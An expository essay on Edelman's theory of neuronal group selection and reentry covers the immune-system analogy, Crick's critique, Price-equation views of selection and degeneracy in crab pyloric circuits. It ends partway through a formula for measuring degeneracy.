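# Neuronal group selection and reentrant signaling as the basis of primary consciousness

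## What the theory says and the terms it uses

The theory of neuronal group selection (TNGS), also called Neural Darwinism, is an account of how vertebrate brains develop, adapt and give rise to conscious experience. Gerald Edelman (1929–2014), an American biologist, proposed it. He shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on antibodies and then turned to studying embryos and the brain. Edelman held that a brain adapts by selection. Development produces a large stock of varied circuits, and experience strengthens the ones that happen to serve the animal. He also held that brain areas coordinate their activity by exchanging signals in both directions at once, which he called reentry, and that conscious experience depends on this exchange. Seth (2014), a former member of Edelman's institute, traces the ideas of variation and selection through Edelman's whole career in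 an obituary, *Darwin's neuroscientist*.

### Two observations

Edelman's (1993) review article *Neural Darwinism*, which shares its title with his 1987 book, starts from two facts that he thought the prevailing view of the brain could not accommodate. The first is that individual brains differ greatly in their molecules, cells, anatomy and physiology, and in the resulting behavior. The psychologist Karl Lashley noted this in 1947 but could not explain it. No engineer would expect a machine to work reliably if its parts varied this much from one copy to the next, yet the members of a species develop the abilities typical of their species.

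The other fact is that the world comes without labels. Nothing in the light, sound and pressure that reach a newborn animal marks where one object stops and the next begins, or which differences matter. The animal has to inherit or create its own criteria. Edelman called the result perceptual categorization: sorting signals into kinds that are useful to the organism, without labels from outside. To show how far animals can take this, he cited Richard Herrnstein's experiments, in which pigeons that had seen a few photographs of fish responded correctly to large numbers of new ones. Such experiments reward the birds for pecking at the right pictures, so they are better evidence that animals can generalize without language than that they can sort without outside guidance.

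Edelman opposed the view that the brain is a kind of computer, in which the wiring and the meanings of signals are more or less fixed and differences between brains are noise. In an interview titled *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (2004) argued that a system that works by selection needs diversity, because without it the brain would have nothing to select from.

### Selection and instruction

In instruction, the incoming signal specifies the form of the response, whereas in selection a range of variants exists before the signal arrives, and the signal only amplifies some of them. Edelman took this distinction from immunology, where antibodies are the standard example of selection. In his 1987 book, he described the brain as "more akin in its workings to evolution than to computation or information processing" (quoted in *Determination through Universals*, 2013).

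In a Web of Stories video, Gerald Edelman described three steps common to every selectional process. Something must generate diversity, the variants must encounter whatever they have to match, and those that fit must increase in number or strength. In evolution, mutation generates diversity, animals compete in an environment, and the fitter ones leave more offspring. In the brain, development and experience produce a huge stock of variant circuits, signals run through them, and the synapses of the matching circuits grow stronger.

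The parallel with evolution is looser than the word "Darwinism" suggests. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, a paper on whether natural selection could operate inside the brain, uses the stricter biological definition, in which a unit of selection must replicate and pass on its variations. A synapse does not replicate when it grows stronger, so the paper classes the models from Edelman's group as a type of hill climbing, a search that tries variations and keeps the ones that do better. Edelman acknowledged the difference, writing that selection by experience works through differential amplification of synapses, whereas evolution works through differential reproduction. The publisher's description of *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1987) likewise compares the nervous system to natural selection but assigns it different mechanisms. The theory's contrast between selection and instruction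 still holds, because it requires only that variants exist beforehand. On this account, the brain lacks the copying that lets evolution accumulate improvements over many generations.

### The neuronal group

The unit of selection is the neuronal group, a collection of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. The group's borders shift as synapses change and as different signals arrive.

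Edelman had several reasons for placing selection at the level of groups of neurons instead of the single neuron. Cells in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, are so densely connected to their neighbors that one could hardly act alone. A group also survives the death of some of its members. The branches of cortical neurons spread and overlap so widely that an orderly exchange between one particular cell and another is hard to imagine.

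Edelman said that the theory's central prediction was the existence of neuronal groups that selection acts on, and that the theory should be abandoned if this prediction failed. His most direct evidence came from recordings that Charles Gray and Wolf Singer made in the visual cortex of cats in 1989. While a bar moved across the cat's field of view, single neurons and the summed electrical activity of the tissue around them oscillated together at about 40 cycles per second, and they stopped when the bar was gone. This is good support for the claim that neighboring neurons act collectively, but it doesn't show whether experience selects some groups over others, since a brain wired strictly by instruction rather than selection could also synchronize.

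### The three tenets

**Developmental selection.** Genes start a process in which the cells of a vertebrate brain divide, migrate, stick to one another, extend and withdraw branches and, in some regions, die in large numbers. Because this process depends partly on chance, genes do not specify the exact wiring, and individuals who share the general plan of a brain region differ in its fine anatomy. Selection depends on molecular conditions and on the activity of the young neurons, because correlated firing influences which adhesion molecules the cells make and hence which structures persist. The variant circuits that development leaves in a brain region are called its primary repertoire.

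Many circuits in a repertoire can do the same job although their structures differ. Edelman called this degeneracy, and he and his colleagues later devised a way to measure it. It differs from redundancy, the usual safeguard in engineering, in which identical copies do the same job and will all fail at the same unforeseen problem.

In **experiential selection**, the animal's behavior continues to change the strengths of its synapses after most of the anatomy is in place, with little further change in the wiring. Selection acts on variation in the effectiveness of whole populations of synapses, both within groups and between them. It depends on correlations between signals as the animal acts, with a bias toward outcomes that matter to the animal. This produces the secondary repertoire, the circuits within the primary repertoire that experience has favored and that are more likely than their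 rivals to respond when similar signals recur. Edelman distinguished this process from connectionist models, in which, as he saw them, individual connections between single neurons store the information.

The bias comes from value systems, inborn circuits that signal how salient an event is for the organism. They influence which synapses change by releasing neuromodulators, chemicals that act on many synapses over a wide area. For one simulated creature, Edelman's group chose the value "seeing is better than not seeing". Whenever the center of the creature's retina received strong stimulation, the simulation strengthened the synapses that had been active shortly before. This made the same activity more likely to recur, although the rule contained no description of a correct eye movement and no list of objects. Edelman stressed that nobody outside the system computes an error for it.

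The 1993 review does not list value among the basic mechanisms and introduces it only with the simulations. *Biology of consciousness* (Edelman, Gally and Baars, 2011) later made it part of experiential selection, as a constraint on where and how much synapses change. The paper also applies the slogan "neurons that fire together wire together" to developmental selection, although it describes learning in adult brains equally well, and has experiential selection begin before development ends. The distinction between these two tenets is therefore one of emphasis, on anatomy in developmental selection and on synaptic strength in experiential selection.

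**Reentry.** A map is a brain area whose layout preserves the order of a feature or of a sensory surface, such as the retina or the skin. The visual cortex alone has many maps, with different areas specialized for color, motion and form, and anatomists have found no master map that combines their results. A computer could combine these results by giving every position an address that all its parts can look up. Edelman argued that brains have no such addresses because their local wiring is too irregular, so the maps have to coordinate themselves.

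In reentry, joint activity selects from a varied set of possible pathways between groups in different maps. Groups that respond to the same stimulus at the same time tend to strengthen some of the connections between them, which links responses in separate maps. The smallest arrangement that can do this is a pair of maps with connections in both directions, which Edelman called a classification couple. Suppose one map responds to an object's outline and the other to its movement. Signals from the object reach each map by a separate channel and activate some groups in each. Those groups signal to one another, and the connections between them strengthen. After several encounters, a particular pattern of groups in the outline map and a particular pattern in the movement map respond together, and the pair of patterns serves as a category without anyone having designed it.

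Real perception involves the body and more than two maps. A global mapping is a loop of sensory and motor maps through which an animal's own movements, such as turning its head or running a hand along an edge, contribute to categorization. *Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (2021), which reconstructs one of his talks from notes, lists three steps, each dependent on the one before: two-way links between groups, experience that selects associations among them, and global mappings that yield perceptual categories and plans for action.

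### Two definitions of reentry, and why it is not feedback

In 1993 Edelman defined reentry as ongoing, parallel signaling between separate neuronal groups that is bidirectional and recursive and runs along many ordered anatomical connections. "Recursive" means that the results of selection in one map travel to another, alter what happens there, and come back altered. The definition covers exchanges within a single map, between areas of the cortex, between the cortex and the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), and in longer loops through the basal ganglia and the cerebellum.

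Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, narrowed the definition of reentry. They call a process reentrant when two local populations of excitatory neurons stimulate each other at the same time. No single cell needs a return connection from the cell it contacts. The basal ganglia send out mostly inhibitory signals, so a loop through them that counted as reentry in 1993 would seem to fall outside the later definition. The narrower definition is also easier to test, since an anatomist can look for excitatory fibers running both ways and a physiologist can check whether both populations are active together. But it doesn't mention learning, so a network with fixed connections and mutual excitation would satisfy it. Such a network would not fit Edelman's description in the Web of Stories interview, where he said reentry is itself a process of changing synaptic strengths.

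Edelman insisted throughout that reentry differs from feedback in the control engineer's sense. His example of feedback was an amplifier. The engineer puts in a sine wave and wants a larger copy of it at the output. If the output departs from that copy, the circuit sends a signal proportional to the error back along a dedicated wire to reduce the error. This kind of feedback requires a known target, a designated input and output, and a path set in advance.

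The two halves of the cerebral cortex, for example, exchange signals through about 200 million fibers of the corpus callosum. Their maps are similar but not identical. When signals arrive from the senses, both halves send signals to each other at the same time over many fibers. Neither half is the input or the output, and no part of the brain holds a correct answer from which to compute an error. Some circuits on the two sides fall into synchrony and their connections strengthen, which is what the theory means by selection.

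The distinction between reentry and feedback is sound as long as "feedback" keeps its engineering meaning, but it is less clear in ordinary use. In the same interview, Edelman spoke of reentry and "constant correction" as the source of synchronous circuits. He also credited reentry with resolving conflicts between maps, which is a kind of correction even without a preset target. Edelman and Gally note that other researchers call the same process "recurrent", "recursive" or "top-down and bottom-up", and they treat the choice of word as largely a matter of taste. A system described as recurrent may or may not, therefore, have reentry in Edelman's sense. That depends on whether signals pass both ways at once, along many parallel paths, between populations that selection has shaped.

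### Primary consciousness

Primary consciousness is awareness of a present scene, without language or a concept of past and future. Edelman and colleagues attribute it to animals without language and regard it as essential in humans too. They propose that it depends on reentry between areas toward the back of the cortex, each devoted to one of the senses, and areas further forward that deal with memory and the control of action. The relevant memory is value-category memory, which stores past categories together with the value they had for the organism. Edelman called the resulting scene the remembered present. At any moment, a shifting set of reentrantly linked neuronal groups, mostly in the thalamus and cortex, sustains the conscious state. Edelman and his colleague Giulio Tononi called this set the dynamic core. Higher-order consciousness is the capacity to be conscious of being conscious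 and to think about a past and a future. In its full form, it requires language.

Edelman claimed in 1993 that the theory could explain consciousness "without further assumptions". Value-category memory and the particular anatomy of the thalamus and cortex are not among the three tenets, so the claim is true only if they follow from those tenets.

### From 1978 to 2011

The theory addressed consciousness from the start. *The Mindful Brain* (Edelman and Mountcastle, 1978) contains an essay by each author. Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist, described the cortex as an assembly of small local modules. Edelman proposed that such circuits form degenerate repertoires open to selection, and that the conscious state results from "phasic reentrant signaling" that associates stored patterns with current input. They had presented the papers at a meeting in June 1977, which is why Edelman's later work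 sometimes dates the origin of reentry to that year.

*Neural Darwinism* (1987) set out the full argument that categories arise by selection among variant circuits. *The Remembered Present* (1989) applied the theory to consciousness. According to Seth, it aimed to explain properties of experience by matching them with properties of neural activity, while others sought only brain activity that accompanies experience.

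In the same year Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, attacked the program in "Neural Edelmanism". Edelman replied in 1993 that his critics had misunderstood selection. Seth, an admirer, thinks Crick's gibe has lost force now that neuroscientists pay more attention to the dynamics of populations of neurons. That shift supports the idea of the neuronal group more than the claim that groups compete as preexisting variants, because a researcher can study populations and still reject that claim.

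Edelman and Tononi developed the dynamic core in *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000), and Edelman summarized the whole theory in *Naturalizing consciousness* (2003). In the 2011 paper, Edelman, Joseph Gally and the psychologist Bernard Baars combined it with Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many otherwise separate processes. They treated the two as complementary, with reentry in the dynamic core supplying the mechanism and each broadcast being a momentary "snapshot" of the core's activity.

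## Antibodies: the immune system as the model for the brain

When Edelman turned to the brain, he already had the immune system as an example of selection inside a single body. Antibodies are proteins that bind to foreign molecules, called antigens, and an animal can make them against substances that neither it nor its ancestors ever met. Early in the twentieth century, chemists injected animals with newly synthesized compounds and found that the animals made antibodies that bound to those compounds. Inheritance alone can hardly prepare an animal for a new compound. The book chapter *Evolution Within the Body* points out that natural selection among organisms fits them to past environments and does not guarantee that they will suit the present one.

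### From templates to clones

In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed an instruction theory, in which the body makes one kind of antibody molecule and each molecule takes its final shape from the antigen it meets. *Brains, computation, and selection* (Patton and Parisi, 1989), a skeptical review of Edelman's 1987 book, notes that this theory was widely accepted before Edelman's antibody work.

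Pauling's theory easily explained the response to synthetic compounds, since a template can have any shape. It explained immune memory less well. An animal responds faster and more strongly the second time it meets an antigen, often years later, and on a template theory some of the antigen would have to stay in the body all that time. The theory also did not explain why animals rarely make antibodies against their own tissues, which contain many possible templates.

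Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist, proposed a selection theory in 1955. The blood already contains small amounts of a great many antibodies, the antigen attaches to the ones that fit, and the body then makes more of those. In 1957 the Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet moved selection from molecules to cells. In his clonal selection theory, each antibody-making lymphocyte (a type of white blood cell) makes antibodies of one kind only and carries samples of them on its surface as receptors. Later work filled in the mechanism:

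1. Each lymphocyte, as it develops, cuts and rejoins segments of its antibody genes in a partly random way, so different cells end up with different receptors. The body removes or silences many of the cells that bind its own tissues. No foreign antigen takes part in this step.
2. An antigen enters the body and binds to the few cells whose receptors happen to fit it.
3. Those cells divide, usually with help from other immune cells. Each one founds a clone, and many of its descendants release antibodies in quantity. During these divisions the antibody genes mutate at an unusually high rate, and the descendants that bind the antigen most tightly go on to multiply the most.
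4. Some descendants survive for years as memory cells. The body now has more cells that fit this antigen than it had before, and they bind it better, which is why the second response is faster.

Because of the mutations in the third step, the immune system copies the selected cells with small changes and then selects again, so it is not limited to a fixed stock of cells.

### What Edelman found and what he carried over

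Edelman broke the sulfur bonds that hold an antibody together and showed that the molecule consists of separate chains, two light and two heavy. Rodney Porter, who shared the 1972 Nobel Prize with him, worked on antibody structure independently in Britain. Researchers later found that one end of each chain varies from antibody to antibody, and that these variable ends bind the antigen. Seth singles out a 1961 paper in which Edelman and three colleagues reported structural differences between antibodies that recognize different antigens.

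Pauling's theory predicts that antibodies differ only in how they fold. If their chains differ, the difference lies in the genes that encode them, and immunologists know of no way for an antigen to encode its shape in a gene. The chemistry was therefore strong evidence against the template theory, but it took other evidence to show that the right cells existed before the antigen arrived. Seth credits Edelman with the insight of "evolution within the body", but Jerne and Burnet had proposed selection before Edelman did this work.

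The main steps of the immune response have counterparts in Edelman's theory of the brain.

| | Immune system | Brain, according to Edelman |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variants | Random joining of gene segments | Chance events in the growth of neurons |
| What does the recognizing | A lymphocyte with one kind of receptor | A neuronal group with its own pattern of connections |
| What happens to the winners | The cells multiply | The synapses strengthen |
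| What remains afterward | Memory cells | A secondary repertoire that responds more readily |

Degeneracy carries over well, since many different antibodies can bind the same antigen, some tightly and some loosely.

Other parts of the theory have no counterpart in clonal selection. A lymphocyte has mostly succeeded once it binds the antigen. A neuronal group can respond strongly to a stimulus while the animal does something useless, so the theory needs value systems to bias which responses grow stronger. Reentry has no counterpart either, because clonal selection has no maps whose responses to an object must be consistent with one another. The analogy therefore supports developmental and experiential selection, but reentry, the third tenet and the basis of the theory's account of consciousness, needs other evidence.

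Edelman also saw a molecular link between the immune system and the brain. In the 1970s his team isolated N-CAM, a protein that helps neurons stick to one another, and its gene sequence later showed that it is related to antibodies. This encouraged him to think that selection might also operate in the embryo and the brain. The relation is weak evidence for that idea, since related molecules often serve quite different processes.

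In immunology, "instruction" means that the antigen acts as a mold for the antibody. Edelman applied the word to any theory in which the brain processes information, because he thought such theories assume categories fixed in advance. Patton and Parisi complain that he never defined the term, and they worked out what he meant only from the immunological literature. They also doubt that information-processing theories must assume fixed categories. David Marr, whose computational theory of vision was Edelman's main target, had explicitly set aside the question of how people recognize kinds of objects, so he could hardly have assumed fixed categories for them. Refuting Pauling's mold theory does not settle whether a brain that computes must be instructed in the same sense.

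### How large a repertoire has to be

Pre-existing variants help only if at least one of them fits whatever turns up. A short calculation shows how many that takes. Suppose that each element of a repertoire recognizes a randomly chosen signal with probability p, independently of the others. One element misses the signal with probability 1 − p, and all N elements miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one recognizes it is therefore

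1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.00001, or one in 100,000, the results are as follows.

| Size of repertoire, N | Average number of elements that recognize a signal | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | above 99.99% |

In a repertoire of 100,000 elements, each signal has one match on average. But some signals have two or three matches and others have none, so more than a third go unrecognized. With a million elements, almost every signal has a match, and typically about ten. Degeneracy is thus a by-product of reliable coverage, because a repertoire large enough to recognize almost every signal will contain several different matches for most of them.

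A smaller repertoire can reach the same coverage if its elements are less specific. With p = 0.01, 500 elements recognize more than 99% of signals. But each element responds to one signal in every hundred, so its response gives little information about which signal arrived. A repertoire therefore has to be large if it must both recognize nearly every signal and distinguish between signals.

This explains how animals can make antibodies against newly invented compounds, because the body holds very many lymphocytes. It is harder to apply to brains, partly because there is no agreed value of p for neuronal groups. A repertoire of a million separate groups with 1,000 neurons each would need a billion neurons, and the human cortex has only about 16 billion for all its maps. Smaller groups would require fewer neurons. Neighboring groups also share many of their inputs, so their chances of recognizing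 a signal are not independent, and a repertoire of related groups covers less than the formula predicts. However, real signals are far from random, and evolution has had time to bias circuits toward the common ones. Synapses can also change until a poor match becomes a good one, which reduces the number of variants a brain needs. But a brain that relies more on such changes relies less on selection among ready-made circuits.

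### Crick's objection and the replies

Francis Crick argued against the theory in "Neural Edelmanism" (1989) and in a public talk at the University of California, San Diego, where, according to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, he said that Edelman's book contained misleading claims about itself. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) quotes the article's main points and the exchange of letters that followed.

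Crick accepted that strengthening a synapse could stand in for an increase in the number of cells, and he called this a legitimate use of the idea of selection. But he objected that a "theory of synaptic selection" "would describe almost all theories of neural nets". Selection among groups would set Edelman's theory apart, but Crick found no worthwhile analogy there with natural selection. In Edelman's simulation of the cortical map of touch, a confused mass of connections turned into fairly distinct groups. Crick thought this change was too extreme to count as selecting groups that already existed, and he suggested calling it "group formation" instead.

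Richard Michod, an evolutionary biologist, replied that he had reached the opposite conclusion. In natural selection, differences in how well organisms fit their environment lead to differences in reproduction, and the rules of heredity turn these into changes in how common each genotype is. In the brain, differences in the connections of neuronal groups lead to differences in how they first respond to a stimulus, and the rules of synaptic change turn these into changes in how likely each group is to respond again. Michod's parallel replaces reproductive success with the probability of responding, so it doesn't require circuits to multiply.

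Edelman relied on the same substitution and cited Michod against his critics, but his own wording partly supports Crick. He wrote that in the mature brain, variation and selection appear mainly in the differential amplification of synapses, which results in "neuronal group formation". On this description, selection acts on synapses and produces groups. The further claim that groups then compete as units needs separate evidence from real cortex.

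### Two meanings of selection

Fernando and colleagues argue that Crick, Michod and Edelman were talking past one another because "selection" has a broad meaning and a narrow one. They take the broad meaning from an equation by the population geneticist George Price. For a set of neuronal groups, let z measure how well a group's wiring suits a given stimulus, and let w be the factor by which experience multiplies the group's chance of responding. With W and Z as the averages of w and z over the whole set, Price's equation is

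W × ΔZ = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

The left side is the change in average fit, multiplied by the average amplification. The first term on the right, the covariance, is large when the groups that fit best are also amplified most. The second term is the average change in fit within the groups, weighted by their amplification.

In one example, one of four groups suits the stimulus (z = 1) and the other three do not (z = 0). If experience doubles the first group's chance of responding and leaves the others alone, the average fit rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The wiring of each group stays the same, so the entire gain comes from the covariance. In a second example, none of the four groups suits the stimulus at first, and experience rewires one until it does. The average fit rises from 0 to 0.25, but the groups' relative chances of responding do not change, so the entire gain comes from the second term.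 An outside observer would see improvement in both cases, but only the first is selection among groups.

In these terms, Crick's complaint about the touch simulation is that the second term of Price's equation accounted for most of the change. Fernando and colleagues concede that the problem is real. They answer in part that selection in Price's sense can operate on groups once they are stable. They also point out that competition among synapses inside a group appears as part of the second term at the level of groups. The same event can therefore be both selection of synapses and reshaping of a group, which is close to what Crick said. The equation makes the dispute measurable in principle, but as of 2012 nobody had applied it to simulated networks whose groups were still forming.

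Price's test is easy to pass. Price himself remarked that his equation describes tuning a radio to a station as readily as evolution. Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the evidence well, has the same mathematical form as a standard equation for natural selection. Some kinds of learning from reward also have this form.

For the narrow meaning, Fernando and colleagues use the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of a unit of evolution. Such a unit multiplies, its copies resemble it, and the copying is sometimes inexact. Fire multiplies but doesn't qualify, because a new fire doesn't inherit the particular features of the one that lit it. A mule is alive but doesn't qualify either, because it leaves no offspring. Neuronal groups also don't multiply, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory is selectionist but should not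 be called Darwinism.

Search methods can be classified by how much their candidates share. In Edelman's theory, as in learning from reward, many candidates compete without passing anything on. The adaptive immune system, which Edelman took as his model for the brain, belongs in the other class with genetic evolution, because lymphocytes copy their successful genes. His theory of the brain does not include this power to copy what succeeds.

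### What copying would add

This matters because, as the repertoire calculation suggests, no stock of ready-made variants will contain a solution when solutions are rare enough. In an example from Fernando and colleagues, a random pool of RNA molecules, each 100 units long, needs on the order of 10 billion members for an even chance of containing one particular simple enzyme, and later estimates are at least ten times higher. In simulations where RNA molecules mutate and copy themselves, a population of about 10,000 typically reaches its target within about 100 generations. The two cases had different targets, so the figures show only roughly how much copying can reduce the number of molecules needed.

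Their own experiment isolates the effect better. They searched for a network that would steer a simulated robot toward a white triangle and away from a white rectangle under changing light, with 1.0 as a perfect score. One method kept 100 candidate networks on a grid, gave the better ones more chances to produce mutated offspring, and let the offspring replace weaker neighbors. It scored 1.0 in all 85 runs. A second method gave better networks the same extra chances, but an offspring could replace only its own parent, so a good design never spread. It averaged 0.38 and never exceeded 0.51. Methods that improved a single candidate and restarted when stuck averaged 0.15 or less.

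The comparison is clean, but it covers only one task, which the authors chose because it is hard and its few good solutions lie far apart. They acknowledge that hill climbing can do as well or better where good solutions are easy to reach, and that networks in real brains don't develop this way. Learning also doesn't require copying. Van Belle argued in 1997 that Edelman's groups amount to little more than random search, because they neither copy themselves nor return to an earlier state after a bad change. Fernando and colleagues reject this, because models in which reward adjusts unreliable synapses improve steadily without copying or undoing bad changes.

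### Could neural patterns copy themselves?

The same authors propose that the brain may contain true replicators after all, and they describe several ways this could work. In the first, a pattern of connections is copied from one layer of neurons to another. Parallel fibers run from the first layer to matching positions in the second, whose neurons are only weakly connected to each other. When random stimulation makes the first layer fire, its connections determine which neurons tend to fire just after which others. The fibers carry this timing to the second layer, where a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker when the order is reversed. The second layer gradually develops connections that would produce the same timing, and so comes to resemble the first.

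The difficulty is that many different circuits produce the same timing, and their number grows with the size of the circuit. Early versions of the model needed special neurons to correct errors, and with them evolved networks of 20 to 30 neurons, far fewer than the hundreds to thousands in one of Edelman's groups. A later version does without the correcting neurons by letting a cell in the second layer fire readily only when signals from both layers reach it together.

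In a second proposal, the brain copies activity instead of wiring. The neurobiologist William Calvin suggested that patterns of firing spread across the cortex in a mosaic of hexagons, but Fernando and colleagues found no evidence for the ring of excitation around each cell that his scheme requires. They instead propose layers of neurons that can stay either on or off, with inhibition controlling when one layer passes its pattern to the next. In a third proposal, the units are overlapping paths that activity takes through a single network, and new connections vary those paths.

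The evidence in 2012 was circumstantial. One study suggested that a neuron can acquire another's pattern of inputs, which the authors call the lower limit of copying a circuit. Other experiments showed that repeated patterns of stimulation, or firing patterns that arise as rats move about, can reshape connections. Those results show that activity can train a circuit, which the copying models require, but not that one circuit copies another's wiring. The authors concluded that nobody yet knew whether the brain contains units of evolution.

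Later work has mostly added models. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* combined selection with known forms of plasticity and reached solutions much faster, but it notes that nobody had demonstrated neuronal copying experimentally. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* criticizes the original theory on different grounds, describing it as a single round of variation and selection, even if that round lasts for years. Brains add and remove synapses throughout life, which could supply repeated rounds. But those changes take hours or days, too slow for solving a problem in one's head, so the paper offers a model of how evolution could run faster. Such models show that copying is possible with parts that brains have or might have, but they cannot show that it happens.

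### A test for selection

The dispute yields four conditions for judging whether a system works by selection. The first three define selection, and the fourth applies only to full evolution.

1. **Variants precede the signal.** The circuit that wins, or one very like it, must already exist before the experience that favors it.
2. **The signal does not specify the new form.** It may change which variants prevail, but it must not mold them to fit. This is a matter of degree, because experience can amplify a group and rewire it at the same time. In Price's terms, the covariance should account for most of the improvement. Changes within the variants count against selection at that level only when the signal directs them, since random mutation belongs to the second term too.
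3. **Some variants are amplified over others.** They must gain in number, strength or chance of responding relative to their rivals.
4. **Winners are copied with variation.** The copies must inherit what made the original succeed, and some must differ from it in ways they can pass on.

Antibodies as Pauling described them don't meet the first two conditions, whereas lymphocytes meet all four. Edelman claimed only the first three for neuronal groups. Almost any learning network meets the third by strengthening synapses, so his case depends on the first two. To test those, an experimenter has to know what the circuits looked like before the animal learned.

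## Crab stomach circuits: different parts, same function

Edelman's theory assumes that brains are degenerate, meaning that many differently built circuits can do the same job. This is hard to check in the cortex, where nobody can say exactly what job a neuronal group does. It is easier to check in the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles. The ganglion produces a regular pattern of activity, and researchers can identify the same neurons from animal to animal.

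One of its patterns is the pyloric rhythm, which drives regular constrictions of part of the stomach. In lobsters, a cycle takes about a second and a half and has three bursts of firing. The first comes from a pacemaker made up of one anterior burster neuron and two pyloric dilator neurons electrically coupled to it. The lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires next, followed by five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, so the pacemaker silences the other cells, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition wears off, LP sooner than PY.

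### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of this circuit to get the rhythm right. They merged the pacemaker cells into one model neuron and the PY cells into another, which left three neurons joined by seven synapses. Each synapse could take one of five strengths, from zero to a level that almost fixes the voltage of the receiving cell. The three synapses onto the PY neuron had a sixth, very weak setting. The neurons also came in several versions, five for the pacemaker, five for LP and six for PY, which differed in how many ion channels of each type they had in their membranes. The number of possible circuits was therefore

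5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000,

and the team simulated every one, which took several months on a cluster of computers.

About 4.05 million circuits (20%) fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the real rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and accepted a circuit only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed.

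These circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of model neurons occurred among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest setting. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits, on a scale that went up to 100. This synapse is weak in real animals too, which counts in the model's favor.

Two standard deviations allow rather different rhythms, with cycles from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds long. So the team picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit and looked for others that matched each to within 10% on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Most synaptic strengths still varied over the whole range, although the choice of pacemaker largely determined the rhythm's speed. One pair of circuits with very similar firing differed by a factor of three or more in every conductance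 the researchers plotted.

Most combinations failed, however. Some left a neuron silent, some made it fire continuously, and some reversed the firing order of LP and PY. A set of synapses that worked with one set of neurons could produce a quite different rhythm with another. A working circuit needs a suitable combination of properties, and changing one may require changing several others.

The percentages depend on the values the researchers chose to simulate, so they don't show how often a randomly grown circuit would work in an animal. The model also omits two types of neuron and treats each cell as a single electrical compartment. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how nervous systems are built. This is a serious objection, because a simulation can show that different circuits would produce the same rhythm, but not that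 animals' circuits differ in this way.

### Real animals, and circuits under stress

Across the 99 lobsters, the rhythm's cycle period had a standard deviation of 18% of its mean. The relative timing of the cells was steadier. LP began to fire 53% of the way through the cycle on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Ion conductances vary more than the rhythm does. Prinz and colleagues cite recordings of ion currents from the same identified neuron in different animals, in which the density of a given conductance differed severalfold. *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, a commentary on degeneracy, treats such recordings as confirmation that animals with different circuits produce the same rhythm.

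Differences in single currents don't fully establish that circuits with different parts can function the same way, because the circuit's other properties must also compensate for those differences. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, tested this possibility in living cells. They connected stomatogastric neurons of four types to the same model neuron through a dynamic clamp, a device that reads a cell's voltage and injects the current that an artificial synapse or ion channel would produce. They could then vary synapses and membrane properties while the living cell kept its own peculiarities. As the title indicates, suitable settings could compensate for differences in excitability. Each circuit had two cells, one of them artificial, so the experiment shows that compensation is possible with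 real neurons but not how an intact animal achieves it.

A circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so many different settings must produce the same output. Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may therefore behave differently under stress. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls these hidden differences "cryptic" variability and notes that a disturbance can expose them. For example, injecting current into a network of oscillating cells shifts the timing of the bursts by an amount that depends on the strength of the connections.

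Temperature is a more natural disturbance. Warming speeds up ion channels and synapses by different amounts, so it could easily upset the balance between them. Marder's laboratory found that warming crab ganglia within the range the animals commonly encounter sped up the rhythm but barely changed the neurons' relative timing. At higher temperatures, the rhythm became irregular or stopped, and the timing varied more from animal to animal.

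Neuromodulators pose a similar problem. Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested each model in only one chemical state, and that fewer might pass if they had to work in several. Later simulations imposed the effects of dopamine and of a drug that blocks potassium channels. The models that kept behaving correctly still differed widely in some properties.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports a test of 100 models of the pyloric circuit that had different settings but similar rhythms. The rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels. This is a slight problem for Edelman's theory, in which experience acts mainly on synaptic strengths. If a synapse can double in strength without much effect on what the circuit does, strengthening it gives the animal little advantage.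 But a circuit that has to learn may well differ in this respect from one that keeps a steady rhythm.

### Measuring degeneracy and redundancy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, turned the distinction between the two properties into numbers. Their measures use mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If H stands for uncertainty (entropy), the mutual information between a set of elements X and an output O is

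I(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O).

Redundancy is the sum of the information that each element carries about the output, minus the information that all of them carry together:

R = Σ I(Xⱼ; O) − I(X; O).

It is positive when the elements repeat one another. Degeneracy compares subsets of every size. For a system of n elements, take the average information that subsets of size k carry about the output and subtract k/n of the total, which is the share they would carry if information grew in proportion to size. Then add up the results for every k from 1 to n:

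D = Σₖ [average I(Xᵏ; O) − (k/n) × I(X; O)].

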